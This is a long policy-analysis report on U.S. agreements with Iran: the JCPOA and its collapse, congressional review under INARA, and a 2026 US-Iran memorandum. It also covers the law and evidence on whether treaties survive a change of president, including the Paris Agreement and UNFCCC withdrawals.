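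Lois Frankel, a Democratic congresswoman, asked Kerry whether a future president could refuse to abide by the deal. He said "Absolutely", but added that no president would choose to do so if the deal was working.

Some opponents thought the Senate could have improved the deal. Scott Perry, a Republican congressman, told Kerry that Congress had modified about 200 treaties in the past. But Iran and five other powers would have had to accept any change to the deal.

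### From verified compliance to the American exit

Kerry said that before the negotiations Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and had enough enriched uranium for 10 to 12 bombs if it processed the material further. For ten years, the deal limited Iran to enriching uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent, far below weapons grade, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. American officials calculated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough material for one bomb from about two months to a year.

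Iran had to act before it received sanctions relief. It dismantled much of its nuclear equipment, shipped out 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. The United States and the European Union suspended their sanctions in January 2016, after the IAEA verified these steps, as Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (2026) recounts.

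Donald Trump kept renewing the waivers during his first year in office. In January 2018 he renewed them again but said it would be the last time unless the other parties agreed to renegotiate. On 8 May he ended American participation through the Trump administration's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM–11* (2018) and told federal agencies to begin restoring the sanctions, giving companies 90 to 180 days to wind down their business.

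Just Security says that inspectors had verified Iran's compliance up to that point. The article is an opinion piece in favour of diplomacy with Iran, but the Congressional Research Service also noted, four days before the exit, that the administration had not claimed that Iran had breached the deal and failed to correct the breach. Trump objected to the bargain itself, saying in October 2017 that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up.

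The other parties stayed in the deal, but they could not replace the economic benefits Iran had lost. American secondary sanctions target foreign companies, so a European firm could be penalized for trading with Iran even though its own government supported the trade. Iran complained that the remaining parties were not doing enough to preserve its benefits. From July 2019, 14 months after the American exit, the IAEA verified that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits.

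Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, a month after Joe Biden took office. Biden did not immediately rejoin the deal, and his administration's later talks with Iran failed to revive it.

### The snapback, with and without the United States

The Trump administration tried to use snapback in August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal. It argued, in a document published by the United Nations (2020), that the JCPOA was a "non-binding political arrangement" distinct from Resolution 2231, and that leaving the deal did not affect American rights under the resolution.

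The resolution gave that argument some support by naming the United States among the "JCPOA participants". But the remaining participants, apart from Iran, said a country that had left the deal could not trigger the procedure, and the Security Council's president agreed. Secretary-General António Guterres declined to act while the question was uncertain. The United States announced the sanctions were back, but Biden's administration reversed that position the following February.

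Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure on 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had attacked Iranian nuclear sites. The Security Council did not adopt a resolution to continue sanctions relief, or a Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the deadline until April 2026. UN sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the snapback power would have expired, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026).

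China, Iran and Russia rejected the result. They argued that the three European governments had stopped keeping their own commitments and had skipped parts of the dispute procedure. They said Resolution 2231 had therefore expired on 18 October as planned, and they were still contesting the resolution's status in the Security Council that December.

Snapback outlasted the rest of the deal because it didn't depend on an American president's continued support or a new majority in the Security Council. But other governments still had to recognise that a country had triggered it properly. They didn't recognise the 2020 attempt, and two permanent members of the Council refused to recognise the one in 2025.

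The IAEA has also lost its JCPOA authority to monitor enrichment-related sites that contain no nuclear material, though Iran's binding safeguards agreement still covers the material itself. Even with that agreement in force, the agency no longer has continuous knowledge of the programme, a loss Just Security attributes largely to the attacks on Iran.

### Would a treaty have prevented the exit?

*Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) argues that Obama's early decisions contributed to the deal's failure. He did not submit the JCPOA as a treaty, arrange in advance for Congress to approve the result, or even use the formalities of a sole executive agreement. According to the paper, these choices made the deal unusually easy for Trump to abandon.

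The deal was easy to abandon, but Trump also left treaties that the Senate had approved. Koh's *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* lists the withdrawals Trump announced from 2017 on, including those from the 1987 treaty with Moscow banning intermediate-range missiles and the 1955 Treaty of Amity with Iran. Presidents have long claimed the power to withdraw from treaties without the Senate, and courts have declined to settle whether they have it.

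A treaty could still have made leaving slower and more difficult. International law normally requires 12 months' notice where a treaty permits withdrawal but sets no terms for it. If Trump had restored the sanctions before the notice period ended, Iran could have accused the United States of breaking a binding promise. But according to the Congressional Research Service, American law would have let him restore them even if doing so violated international law.

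How the United States lifted its sanctions mattered more than the form of the deal. If the Senate had approved a non-self-executing treaty and Congress had left the sanctions statutes in place, the relief would still have depended on waivers that a president could decline to renew. Repealing those statutes would have protected Iran better, because withdrawing from an agreement does not revive a repealed law. Even then, Trump could have tried to impose new sanctions under the emergency powers that Jimmy Carter used in 1979.

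If the Senate had approved the deal as a treaty, politics might have restrained a new Republican president more than the law. Approval would have needed at least 21 Republican votes if every senator voted, and he would have found it much harder to abandon a deal that so many senators in his own party had voted for. But only seven Republican senators had declined to sign Cotton's letter.

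## Did the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act give Congress control?

Congress passed the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* (INARA) two months before negotiators finished the JCPOA. The act requires the president to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran to Congress and wait before easing sanctions Congress has imposed. He can then ease them unless Congress has passed a law against it, which in practice means overriding his veto. INARA gave Congress information and time, but little power to stop a president who has the support of just over a third of either house.

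Barack Obama waited for Congress to review his 2015 agreement with Iran, but Donald Trump did not wait when he made his own in June 2026, and nobody forced him to.

### What the act requires

Congress defined "agreement" to cover any commitment related to Iran's nuclear programme under which the United States agrees to act, "regardless of the form it takes" and whether or not it is legally binding. The definition also covers annexes, side agreements and technical understandings, including any the governments add later. A president therefore cannot avoid review by calling a deal a political commitment.

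The process has five steps:

1. The president sends the agreement and all related documents to congressional leaders and the relevant committees within five calendar days of reaching it.
2. The secretary of state adds a report on whether the United States could tell if Iran was cheating, and whether the IAEA has enough access, money and staff to do its part. The secretary must assume that Iran could use every means of concealment the agreement does not expressly prohibit.
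3. The president certifies that the agreement meets American nonproliferation objectives and does not jeopardise the country's security.
4. Congress has 30 days to hold hearings and vote. It gave itself 60 days for any agreement that arrived between 10 July and 7 September 2015.
5. Until the review period ends, the president may not waive, reduce or decline to apply statutory sanctions under the agreement. If both houses pass a resolution of disapproval, the ban lasts 12 more days, and a veto adds another ten.

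If Congress enacts a resolution approving the agreement, the president can ease sanctions at once. If it enacts a resolution of disapproval, he cannot ease the statutory sanctions. If it does neither, he can use whatever waiver powers the sanctions laws already give him. Congress also stated in the act that an agreement can begin without a vote.

The Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) points out that even a successful disapproval would leave the agreement in place. It would only prevent the president from delivering the sanctions relief. INARA also does not address sanctions that rest purely on an executive order. The act could hurt the JCPOA because Iran's main reward depended on waiving laws Congress had written. It would have had much less effect on an agreement in which the United States promised something else.

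### Why 34 senators can save a deal

Under INARA, the president can veto a resolution disapproving an agreement, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. An agreement can therefore survive with the support of 34 senators, the same number that can defeat a treaty, or 146 of the 435 House members.

A disapproval resolution might never reach the president for a veto. INARA doesn't protect it from a filibuster, so 41 senators can stop it from reaching a final vote. The Congressional Research Service found no fast track for disapproval in the act, and the act's text supports that finding, although Jack Goldsmith and other commentators wrote in June 2026 that the act provides one. The only fast track is for a bill to restore sanctions after Iran breaks an agreement or the president fails to certify Iran's compliance.

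Congress could have given itself a stronger role because the sanctions were its own laws. It could have taken away the president's power to waive them and required both houses to approve any relief. Such a law would probably have needed a two-thirds majority in each house to survive Obama's veto. Leaving the waivers in place and adding a delay made the act much easier for a president to accept, but it meant that the deal's opponents had to find the votes to block it.

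### The votes of 2015

Obama sent Congress the JCPOA on 19 July 2015, five days after the negotiators finished. The 60-day review period began the next day and ran until 17 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* (2015).

On 10 September, 58 senators voted to end debate on a disapproval resolution and 42 voted against. That was two votes short of the 60 needed, so the resolution never reached a final vote and Obama never had to veto it. If the agreement had been a treaty and only those 42 senators had supported it, it would have fallen 25 votes short of the 67 needed for Senate approval.

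The House held three votes in two days:

| Date | Proposal | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 September | Declare that the review period had not begun, because Obama had not sent the whole agreement | 245 | 186 |
| 11 September | Approve the JCPOA | 162 | 269 |
| 11 September | Bar Obama from waiving certain sanctions until 21 January 2017 | 247 | 186 |

A majority of the House, 269 members, refused to approve the deal, but that was 21 short of the number needed to override a veto. The proposed ban on waivers would have lasted until the day after Obama left office, but it also had to pass the Senate and then get either his signature or a veto override.

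INARA also does not name anyone to settle disputes over whether the president has submitted every required document. The act requires him to submit side agreements, but Congress had not received the IAEA's confidential arrangement with Iran over Parchin. If Obama had not submitted everything, the review period arguably had not started and he still could not waive sanctions. The House voted on a resolution about the missing documents, but it had no legal force. Obama treated the review as complete, and sanctions relief began in January 2016.

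The review did make the administration defend the deal in public. Misztal (2026) argued in *Uncertifiable and Illegal, but Probably Unstoppable* that the debate also prepared the ground for Trump's later withdrawal by showing that majorities in both houses thought the deal inadequate. That is plausible, but Trump had his own reasons for leaving the deal and did not need Congress's permission.

### Certifying Iran's compliance

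INARA continues to apply after the review period. The president must tell Congress about a potentially significant Iranian breach within ten days of receiving credible information about it, and then has 30 days to decide whether the breach is material. Every 180 days, the president must also report to Congress on Iran's nuclear programme, missiles, support for terrorism and human rights record.

Every 90 days, he must decide whether he can certify four things:

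- Iran is fully and verifiably carrying out the agreement.
- It has not committed a material breach, or has corrected any it committed.
- It has done nothing that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons programme.
- The sanctions relief is proportionate to what Iran has done and vital to American national security.

The last condition lets a president withhold certification even if Iran is complying with the deal. Trump did this in October 2017, arguing that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to Iran's concessions. His refusal gave congressional leaders 60 days to introduce a bill restoring the sanctions, but it did not end American participation in the JCPOA.

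Congress had written most of that bill in advance, including its title, and left a blank for the names of the sanctions laws. Only the party leaders or, in the Senate, their designees could introduce it. Nobody could amend it, and the Senate could debate it for no more than ten hours, so a simple majority could pass it. Congress did not restore the sanctions this way, and Trump began restoring them himself the following May.

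The fast-track bill adds little to the president's own powers. A president who wants to keep a deal can certify Iran's compliance, or veto the bill if he cannot certify it, and a president who wants to leave can reimpose the sanctions without the bill. The procedure would be most useful to a president who wanted Congress to share responsibility for ending a deal.

### The June 2026 memorandum

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route, by targeting ships, and the United States blockaded Iranian shipping. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April and mediated further talks. On 14 June, Pakistan's prime minister announced that the United States and Iran had reached an agreement.

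Senators from both parties said the next day that Congress had to review the agreement, Roll Call reported in *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026). Lindsey Graham, a Republican who was sceptical of negotiating with Iran, cited INARA and called for a vote. Tim Kaine, a Democrat who wanted to end the war, said the law required review of any comprehensive nuclear agreement. Trump had said he liked the idea and told reporters, "Send it to Congress, please."

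Trump signed the memorandum in Versailles on 17 June, and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed it in Tehran. The main terms of its 14 paragraphs appear in Arms Control Today's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) and in a legal analysis by Orde Kittrie, a law professor at Arizona State University:

- Both sides would end military operations, and Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz.
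- The United States would begin lifting its blockade and would immediately issue waivers for Iranian oil exports.
- Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to keep its nuclear programme as it was during the talks. The United States would impose no new sanctions and send no additional forces to the region.
- The two governments would negotiate a final deal within 60 days, which they could extend. It would settle what happened to Iran's enriched uranium and end all American sanctions.

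The memorandum contained far less nuclear detail than the JCPOA. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) welcomed it as a way to stop the fighting but acknowledged that it did not block Iran's paths to a weapon.

The White House sent the text to Congress on 18 June. That day, Vice President JD Vance told reporters that the administration could lift the oil sanctions without congressional approval. According to the Washington Examiner's *Vance 'confident' Trump can lift Iran oil sanctions without Congress*, he said, "We actually have an opinion from OLC," referring to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

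Four days later, the Treasury's sanctions office issued a licence authorising the production, delivery and sale of Iranian oil until 21 August, as announced in OFAC's *Issuance of Iran-related General License* (2026). The licence also permitted dollar payments to Iran's central bank. FDD, which opposed the licence, estimated in *Treasury License for Iranian Petroleum Is Unwise and May Be Inconsistent* (2026) that it freed about 67 million barrels of stranded oil worth $8 billion to $9 billion. The dollar figure is the value of the oil, not what Iran earned from it.

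| INARA requirement | JCPOA, 2015 | Memorandum, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send the text within five days | Done | Done |
| Send all side agreements | Disputed | No sign that the administration did |
| Send a verification report and certification | Done | No sign that the administration did |
| Wait for the review period to end before easing statutory sanctions | Done | Treasury issued the oil licence after four days |

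Kittrie and Duncan Hollis, both former State Department lawyers, describe the omissions in *Why Hasn’t the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Vance had said the deal included "gentlemen's agreements", some written and some oral. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, had reportedly described a side letter in which Iran invited the IAEA to inspect its nuclear sites. Nothing on the public record showed that Congress had received any of this.

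Certification would have been awkward for the president, who would have had to tell Congress that the agreement provided an adequate framework for keeping Iran's permitted nuclear activities peaceful. The memorandum's only provision for verification was a promise that the IAEA would supervise the dilution of enriched uranium.

### Did INARA cover the memorandum?

Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once led the Office of Legal Counsel, argued in Executive Functions that the act clearly applied to the memorandum. Iran promised not to build nuclear weapons and to freeze its nuclear programme, so the agreement related to that programme. The United States also promised to act, most obviously by issuing the waivers. Hollis and Kittrie reached the same conclusion, although they disagreed with each other about policy toward Iran. Tess Bridgeman, who supported the memorandum and wanted Congress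 to repeal the act, also thought it applied.

The administration's argument is harder to assess because it has not published the Justice Department's opinion. As late as August, Legis1, a political news service, could describe the opinion only by citing Vance's claim, and there is no sign that the administration has released it since. Outside lawyers have had to guess at its reasoning and have suggested several possibilities.

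On 17 June, before it had an official text to examine, the Congressional Research Service raised the argument that the memorandum might be only an agreement to negotiate, and so might fall outside INARA. The act does not define "nuclear program" or specify how closely an agreement must relate to it. But it requires the secretary of state to assess how well the United States can verify Iran's promises, which suggests that Congress had agreements with verifiable promises in mind.

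This is probably the administration's best argument, but the final text weakens it because Iran promised to freeze its nuclear programme at once, not just to discuss it. The freeze had no inspection arrangements, but the verification report was supposed to reveal such gaps to Congress. It would be strange if a president could avoid review by making an agreement impossible to verify.

Goldsmith thought the administration might do better by arguing that INARA applied only to the JCPOA. Congress wrote the act with Obama's negotiations in mind, and parts of it refer to the interim deal that preceded the JCPOA. But its main duties apply to "the President" and cover any agreement with Iran on its nuclear programme, and the act has no expiry date. Trump's secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had testified in 2025 that Congress had a right to weigh in on any deal.

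Another possible defence is that INARA restricts the easing of statutory sanctions, but the Treasury issued a licence instead of formally waiving each statute. The replacement licence, OFAC's *General License X1* (2026), lists several executive orders in its header among the sanctions concerned. But INARA also forbids the president to "refrain from applying" statutory sanctions under an agreement. FDD says the administration was doing this with two sanctions laws it had not formally suspended.

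Lawyers also disagreed about what would happen if a president never submitted an agreement. The Congressional Research Service thought he could then waive sanctions without waiting, if he had concluded that INARA did not cover the agreement. Goldsmith argued in Executive Functions that the ban depends on the periods Congress set for sending and reviewing an agreement, so a president cannot escape it by withholding the document. Goldsmith's reading is better because the alternative would reward a president for breaking the law. Trump did submit the text, so on an ordinary reading the ban lasted until 18 July.

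The administration could also have claimed that INARA interfered with the president's constitutional control of diplomacy or, because the memorandum ended a war, with his command of the armed forces. The Office of Legal Counsel, which has long taken a broad view of the diplomatic power, could have used that view to interpret INARA narrowly instead of calling it unconstitutional. But although Trump could talk to Iran without Congress, his power to lift statutory sanctions came from Congress. Goldsmith knew of no Supreme Court decision that lets a president ignore the conditions on a power Congress gave him because they get in the way of a negotiation.

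The licence was probably unlawful, based on the published arguments. The unpublished opinion might contain a better defence, but the administration has not let outsiders judge it.

### Why nobody enforced the act

A president who thinks a law does not apply can act on that view until someone stops him. Congress was unlikely to stop Trump in June 2026. His party controlled both houses. Some Republicans were furious about the memorandum, but opponents needed two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Some members also had reason to accept a deal they disliked. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, called the reported terms a surrender but said he would support them to end the war.

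Misztal, whose think tank, JINSA, opposed the memorandum, called INARA little more than a speed bump. He suggested an emergency law requiring congressional approval before any sanctions waiver for Iran took effect. Congress had already given itself a chance to review waivers of some Russian sanctions. But Trump could have vetoed the proposed law too, so it would have needed the same two-thirds majorities.

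Nor were the courts likely to help. Anyone who sues must have standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. Goldsmith went through the possible plaintiffs:

- *Members of Congress* rarely have standing to enforce a law. INARA does not authorise them to sue, and it gives Congress a way to respond by voting.
- *Companies that compete with Iranian oil sellers* might have lost money. They would have had to prove that the licence caused the loss and that blocking it would help.
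- *A party to an oil contract* might have had a better case, by arguing that INARA made the licence invalid and the contract illegal. But Goldsmith was not sure that such a dispute would arise.

A lawsuit was even less practical because a court would have had about two weeks to hear a case before Trump revoked the licence.

### Repeal it or enforce it?

Bridgeman wrote in Just Security the day after the signing that INARA had left Trump with an impossible choice. Obeying it would mean delaying the immediate sanctions relief he had promised Iran, which could restart the war, while ignoring it would damage the rule of law. She wanted Congress to repeal the act, or at least to allow sanctions relief during the review period.

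In her view, Congress had passed INARA as a political ploy that did little for serious oversight and weakened American negotiators. The law was also poorly suited to 2026. The JCPOA was a nuclear deal that required Iran to act before receiving sanctions relief, so a 60-day wait did little harm. The memorandum combined a ceasefire with nuclear promises, and both sides were supposed to start carrying it out at once.

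Kittrie and Miad Maleki, a former Treasury sanctions official, argued for enforcement in FDD's article on the licence. They said that Trump had given up valuable leverage before anyone had verified a nuclear concession, and that pressure from Congress would help him negotiate a better final deal. Trump would also need Congress later, because the memorandum promised to end all American sanctions and a president cannot repeal the statutes behind them. Members would be more likely to vote for repeal if he had involved them from the start.

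Bridgeman was right that a fixed waiting period suits a ceasefire poorly, but that is a reason to change the waiting period, not to abandon the whole act. Congress could let a president ease sanctions immediately in an emergency and still require the side agreements, the verification report and a certification. Trump did not supply those documents either, though they would not have delayed the ceasefire. Nobody can know whether a 30-day wait would have wrecked the memorandum, because Trump did not try it.

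### How the memorandum ended

The ceasefire held for about two weeks. In late June, the United States accused Iran of launching drones at two ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated.

Three tankers were hit in the strait on 7 July, according to the British military (Deccan Chronicle, *US Revokes License that Authorized Sale of Iranian Oil*, 2026). The United States launched new strikes on Iran that day (Schuler, *U.S. Revokes Iran Oil Waiver After Hormuz Attacks, Launches New Military Strikes*, 2026). The Treasury also revoked the oil licence, about six weeks before it was due to expire. Companies had until 17 July to wind down their transactions (Reed Smith, *OFAC revokes Iran General License X*, 2026).

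The review period would have ended one day later. If INARA applied, the oil sanctions relief, including the wind-down, fell entirely within the 30 days when the act prohibited such relief.

The United States reimposed its naval blockade on 14 July. By mid-August, American forces had turned back 55 commercial ships, disabled three and boarded two, according to MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026). The memorandum expired on 17 August. Trump ruled out renewing it, and Iran's foreign ministry said the deadline had become obsolete because the United States had violated the agreement.

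The ministry also said that Iran had "not entered into any negotiations". After the signing, American and Iranian officials met in Switzerland on 21 and 22 June, and their negotiating teams held a second round of talks in Doha on 30 June and 1 July. Arms Control Today says the Doha talks were about how to carry out the memorandum. The ministry's statement may therefore be consistent with the reports of these meetings, if the two sides discussed implementation but never began the promised negotiations on a final deal.

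Vance wrote to Iran's security chief in the autumn to propose direct talks. On 31 October, Iran's foreign minister called the letter positive but saw no need to meet yet. On 12 November, Trump posted that the United States did not need a deal with Iran, because "we've got their money … and we've got their Strait!" He told Vance to focus instead on corruption and crime in Democratic-run American cities, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The next day, the IAEA reported that it still needed access to Isfahan, where Iran was believed to be storing its most highly enriched uranium.

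## Do these commitments survive a change of president?

Most American agreements outlast the president who made them. They deal with food aid, extradition, customs and similar matters, and a new president rarely has a reason to change or end them. The agreements most at risk are the few that a president's opponents have campaigned against, such as the JCPOA, which Donald Trump left in his second year in office.

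### What the survival data show

The best statistical study is Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), which followed 7,966 binding agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. About 400 of them (5 per cent) were treaties. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's annual list. Only 20 per cent had ended by the close of the study. The average agreement had been in force for about 15 years, longer than any president can serve.

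A simple average of how long agreements last would be misleading, because four-fifths of them had not ended yet. Nyarko therefore used survival analysis, a method from medical research. It estimates the *hazard rate*, meaning the risk that an agreement still in force at a given age will then end. The main model was

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

where h₀(t) is the baseline risk for an agreement of age t, x stands for the agreement's characteristics, and β measures how much each characteristic raises or lowers the risk. Besides the form of the agreement, the characteristics included the president who signed it, the partner country, the subject (in 38 categories) and how much support the president had in the Senate.

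Treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after Nyarko controlled for other characteristics. He interpreted the difference as a sign of commitment. Getting two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty is hard, so a president who makes the effort probably means to keep the promise, and other governments can trust it more.

The study has gaps as evidence of what a new president might do. It measured how long agreements stayed in force, not whether a new president ended them. It stopped in 2012, before the JCPOA and the Paris Agreement on climate change. It also left out political commitments, because it relied on *Treaties in Force*, which lists only binding agreements.

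### Do treaties last because they are treaties?

In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) objected that Nyarko had not controlled for how long the governments meant each agreement to last. Many executive agreements are deliberately short-term. Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States and Taiwan made four agreements on surplus American farm goods, changing the products and amounts each time. In survival data, these would appear as four short-lived agreements, even though the two governments had cooperated for a decade.

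Koremenos also used her own random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations, 76 of which included the United States. Among those 76, the executive agreements were far more likely than the treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions, such as commodity prices, and to have a fixed end date. The sample is small, but the differences were statistically significant.

She added that a permanent promise may demand little. The United States belongs indefinitely to the convention against racial discrimination, which in her view required little change in American behaviour. The 1962 coffee agreement was temporary, but it committed the United States to help police export quotas, against its usual free-market principles. The United States probably would not have joined a coffee agreement with no end date.

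*Treaties in Force* also does not record why an agreement ended. Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, pointed out that the other country may have left, or both may have replaced the agreement with a new one. In 1994, for instance, governments replaced the 1947 world trade agreement with one that kept its rules and created the World Trade Organization. The list can also include agreements that everyone has ignored for years or that one side is violating.

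The result may also reflect which promises become treaties. Swaine suggested that presidents and senators may insist on the treaty form for agreements they expect to matter, and those may last longer whatever their form. Treaties made up 20 per cent of the multilateral agreements in Nyarko's data, compared with 5 per cent of all agreements, and agreements with many members are harder to replace. Treaties also made up 94 per cent of extradition agreements. Nyarko could control for the subject of an agreement, but not for how long the president privately expected it to last.

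If the treaty form made American promises more believable, other governments should be asking for it, but Swaine found few clear examples of this. American senators, not Moscow, insisted on the treaty form for both SALT II and the 2002 Moscow Treaty. The Philippines, however, wanted the US Senate to approve a new agreement on American bases. The United States resisted, and the Philippine Senate eventually rejected the agreement.

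Nobody appears to have repeated Nyarko's analysis taking into account how long each agreement was meant to last. Until someone does, his study is good evidence that treaties stay in force longer than executive agreements, but weak evidence that a president could make a particular promise last by sending it to the Senate.

### Who can end an agreement?

The Constitution sets out a procedure for making treaties but not for leaving them. Congress ended the country's treaties with France by statute in 1798, and for much of the nineteenth century people treated termination as a power shared by the president and Congress. In the twentieth century presidents increasingly ended treaties without Congress, as Ballotpedia's *The Evolution of the Presidency Day 4* recounts.

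The Supreme Court has never decided whether a president may withdraw from a treaty on his own. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), it threw out a lawsuit by Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress over President Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan. Carter's decision stood, but the justices did not agree on why the case should be dismissed. Four thought the question was political and not one for judges. Lewis Powell thought the case was premature because Congress had not formally opposed the president. Only William Brennan would have ruled for Carter on the merits, and he relied on the president's power to decide which government to recognise, since Carter was switching recognition from Taipei to Beijing.

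Presidents have acted as if they could withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty on their own. The Senate had approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which Washington and Moscow gave up a class of ground-launched missiles. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Trump gave notice in February 2019, citing Russian violations, and the United States left that August. Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the INF Treaty's limits either, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for an AI treaty.

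Congress tried to delay the next withdrawal, from the Open Skies Treaty. The Senate had approved the treaty in 1993, and it let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. In December 2019 Congress passed a law requiring the administration to notify it 120 days before giving the other members notice of withdrawal. Trump signed the law but objected to the requirement. His administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting 120 days, and the United States left in November. The Office of Legal Counsel advised that the waiting period was unconstitutional because it interfered with the president's control of treaties and diplomacy. Joe Biden decided in 2021 not to rejoin.

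A president has an even freer hand with a sole executive agreement or a political commitment, because nobody else's approval went into it.

Lawyers disagree about how easily a president can withdraw, without Congress, from an agreement that both houses approved by statute. Oona Hathaway, who wants such agreements to replace most treaties, argued in 2008 that this would generally be harder than withdrawing from a treaty. Curtis Bradley argued in a 2018 article that anyone who accepts a president's power to leave treaties has no good reason to deny the same power over these agreements, which contain similar exit clauses and bind the country in the same way.

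Bradley's argument is more convincing than Hathaway's if Congress has said nothing about withdrawal, because a statute that approves an agreement containing an exit clause does not obviously forbid the president to use it. Hathaway's argument becomes much stronger if Congress writes a restriction into the law, as it did for a treaty in 2023.

### The law on leaving NATO

The North Atlantic Treaty lets any member leave on a year's notice. In December 2023 Congress barred the president from suspending, terminating or withdrawing from it unless two-thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes a law allowing it. The restriction, which Biden signed as part of the annual defence bill, also bars the use of federal money for a withdrawal that does not meet these conditions.

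Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith considered an earlier version in 2019. According to *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023), they thought a president could leave a treaty if Congress was silent, but that his power to do so would be "much less certain" if Congress forbade it. They also thought a ban would make judges much more likely to rule on whether a withdrawal was lawful.

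A president who left NATO now would probably be acting in the lowest of Justice Jackson's three categories, because a 2023 law bars withdrawal without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Through that law, Congress has also taken the formal position that Justice Powell found missing in *Goldwater*. But a president's lawyers could argue that the law is unconstitutional, as they did with the notice requirement for leaving the Open Skies Treaty, and somebody would still need standing to sue. The courts have not ruled on the NATO law.

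The law covers only membership, so a president could keep the United States in NATO and still bring troops home or cast doubt on whether he would defend an ally. The treaty leaves room for this, since each member promises to respond to an attack with "such action as it deems necessary".

### Leaving an agreement does not repeal a law

A president can end an international promise without changing related American statutes. The defence treaty with Taiwan expired on 31 December 1979. Congress had already passed the Taiwan Relations Act that March, by 339 votes to 50 in the House and 85 to 4 in the Senate. The act continued commercial and cultural relations with Taiwan and provided for American arms sales. No president could have ended it by notifying Taiwan, and it is still law, although it does not replace the treaty's promise of mutual defence.

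Congress can also repeal an implementing statute while the agreement stays in force. Officials then lose the domestic powers it gave them, but the United States still owes the other country what it promised.

How well a statute protects an agreement from a new president depends on its wording. Congress provided in the NAFTA Implementation Act that some of the Act's main provisions would cease to apply to a country that left the agreement, so withdrawal would have automatically ended the effect of part of the law. A statute that only permits officials to act, like the laws behind the JCPOA's sanctions waivers, offers even less protection.

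### In and out of the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement is the clearest case of an American commitment changing with the president. Barack Obama brought the United States into it in September 2016 as an executive agreement, without a Senate vote. It took effect on 4 November, four days before Donald Trump won the presidential election.

Negotiators had made the Paris Agreement slow to leave. A country must wait three years after the agreement takes effect for it before giving notice, and the withdrawal takes effect at least a year after the notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave, but he could not give notice until 4 November 2019. The United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election Trump lost.

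Biden filed a new acceptance of the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2021, his first day in office. The United States became a member again on 19 February, a United Nations spokesman told 21st Century Chronicle. Rejoining took 30 days, while leaving had taken more than three years from Trump's announcement.

Trump withdrew from the Paris Agreement much faster the second time. He announced the withdrawal on the day he returned to office in January 2025 and notified the United Nations a week later. The exit took effect on 27 January 2026, the date given in the United Nations' official notice, *Paris Agreement* (2025). The three-year waiting period had restarted when Biden rejoined, but it ended in February 2024, before he left office, so it did not delay Trump. It had worked much better after Obama's late acceptance, when it covered most of Trump's first term.

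The United States has been a legal member of the Paris Agreement for nearly nine of the agreement's first ten years, but that figure greatly overstates how durable the commitment was. For almost four of those years, during his first term, Trump had no intention of carrying out Obama's climate policy. An exit clause can delay a government's formal withdrawal, but it cannot make the government try to meet its commitments in the meantime.

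The emissions targets, which are not legally binding, were especially easy to drop. In 2024 the Biden administration pledged further cuts, and the Trump administration abandoned the pledge. Harlan (2026), in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, reported that United Nations scientists said abandoning it had raised the odds of greater warming. They now expect 2.6°C this century if other countries keep their pledges, 0.3°C more than a comparable estimate a year earlier.

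### Leaving a treaty the Senate approved

Senate approval has not stopped President Trump from moving to withdraw the United States from the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, the older treaty on which the Paris Agreement rests. PennFuture's *United States becomes the only nation to foolishly walk away* (2026) notes that the Senate consented to the convention in 1992. Every president since then had kept the United States in it, including Trump in his first term.

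In February 2025 Trump ordered Secretary of State Marco Rubio to identify treaties and international organisations contrary to American interests, Scientific American reported. The review led to a memorandum of 7 January 2026 directing the United States to leave 66 organisations and treaties, including the climate convention, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026).

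The administration gave formal notice of withdrawal on 27 February 2026. E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* described the exit as unprecedented. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, 2026), so as of December 2026 the United States is still legally a party to the convention. However, it is out of the Paris Agreement, and Trump has refused to send a delegation to the annual talks for two years running.

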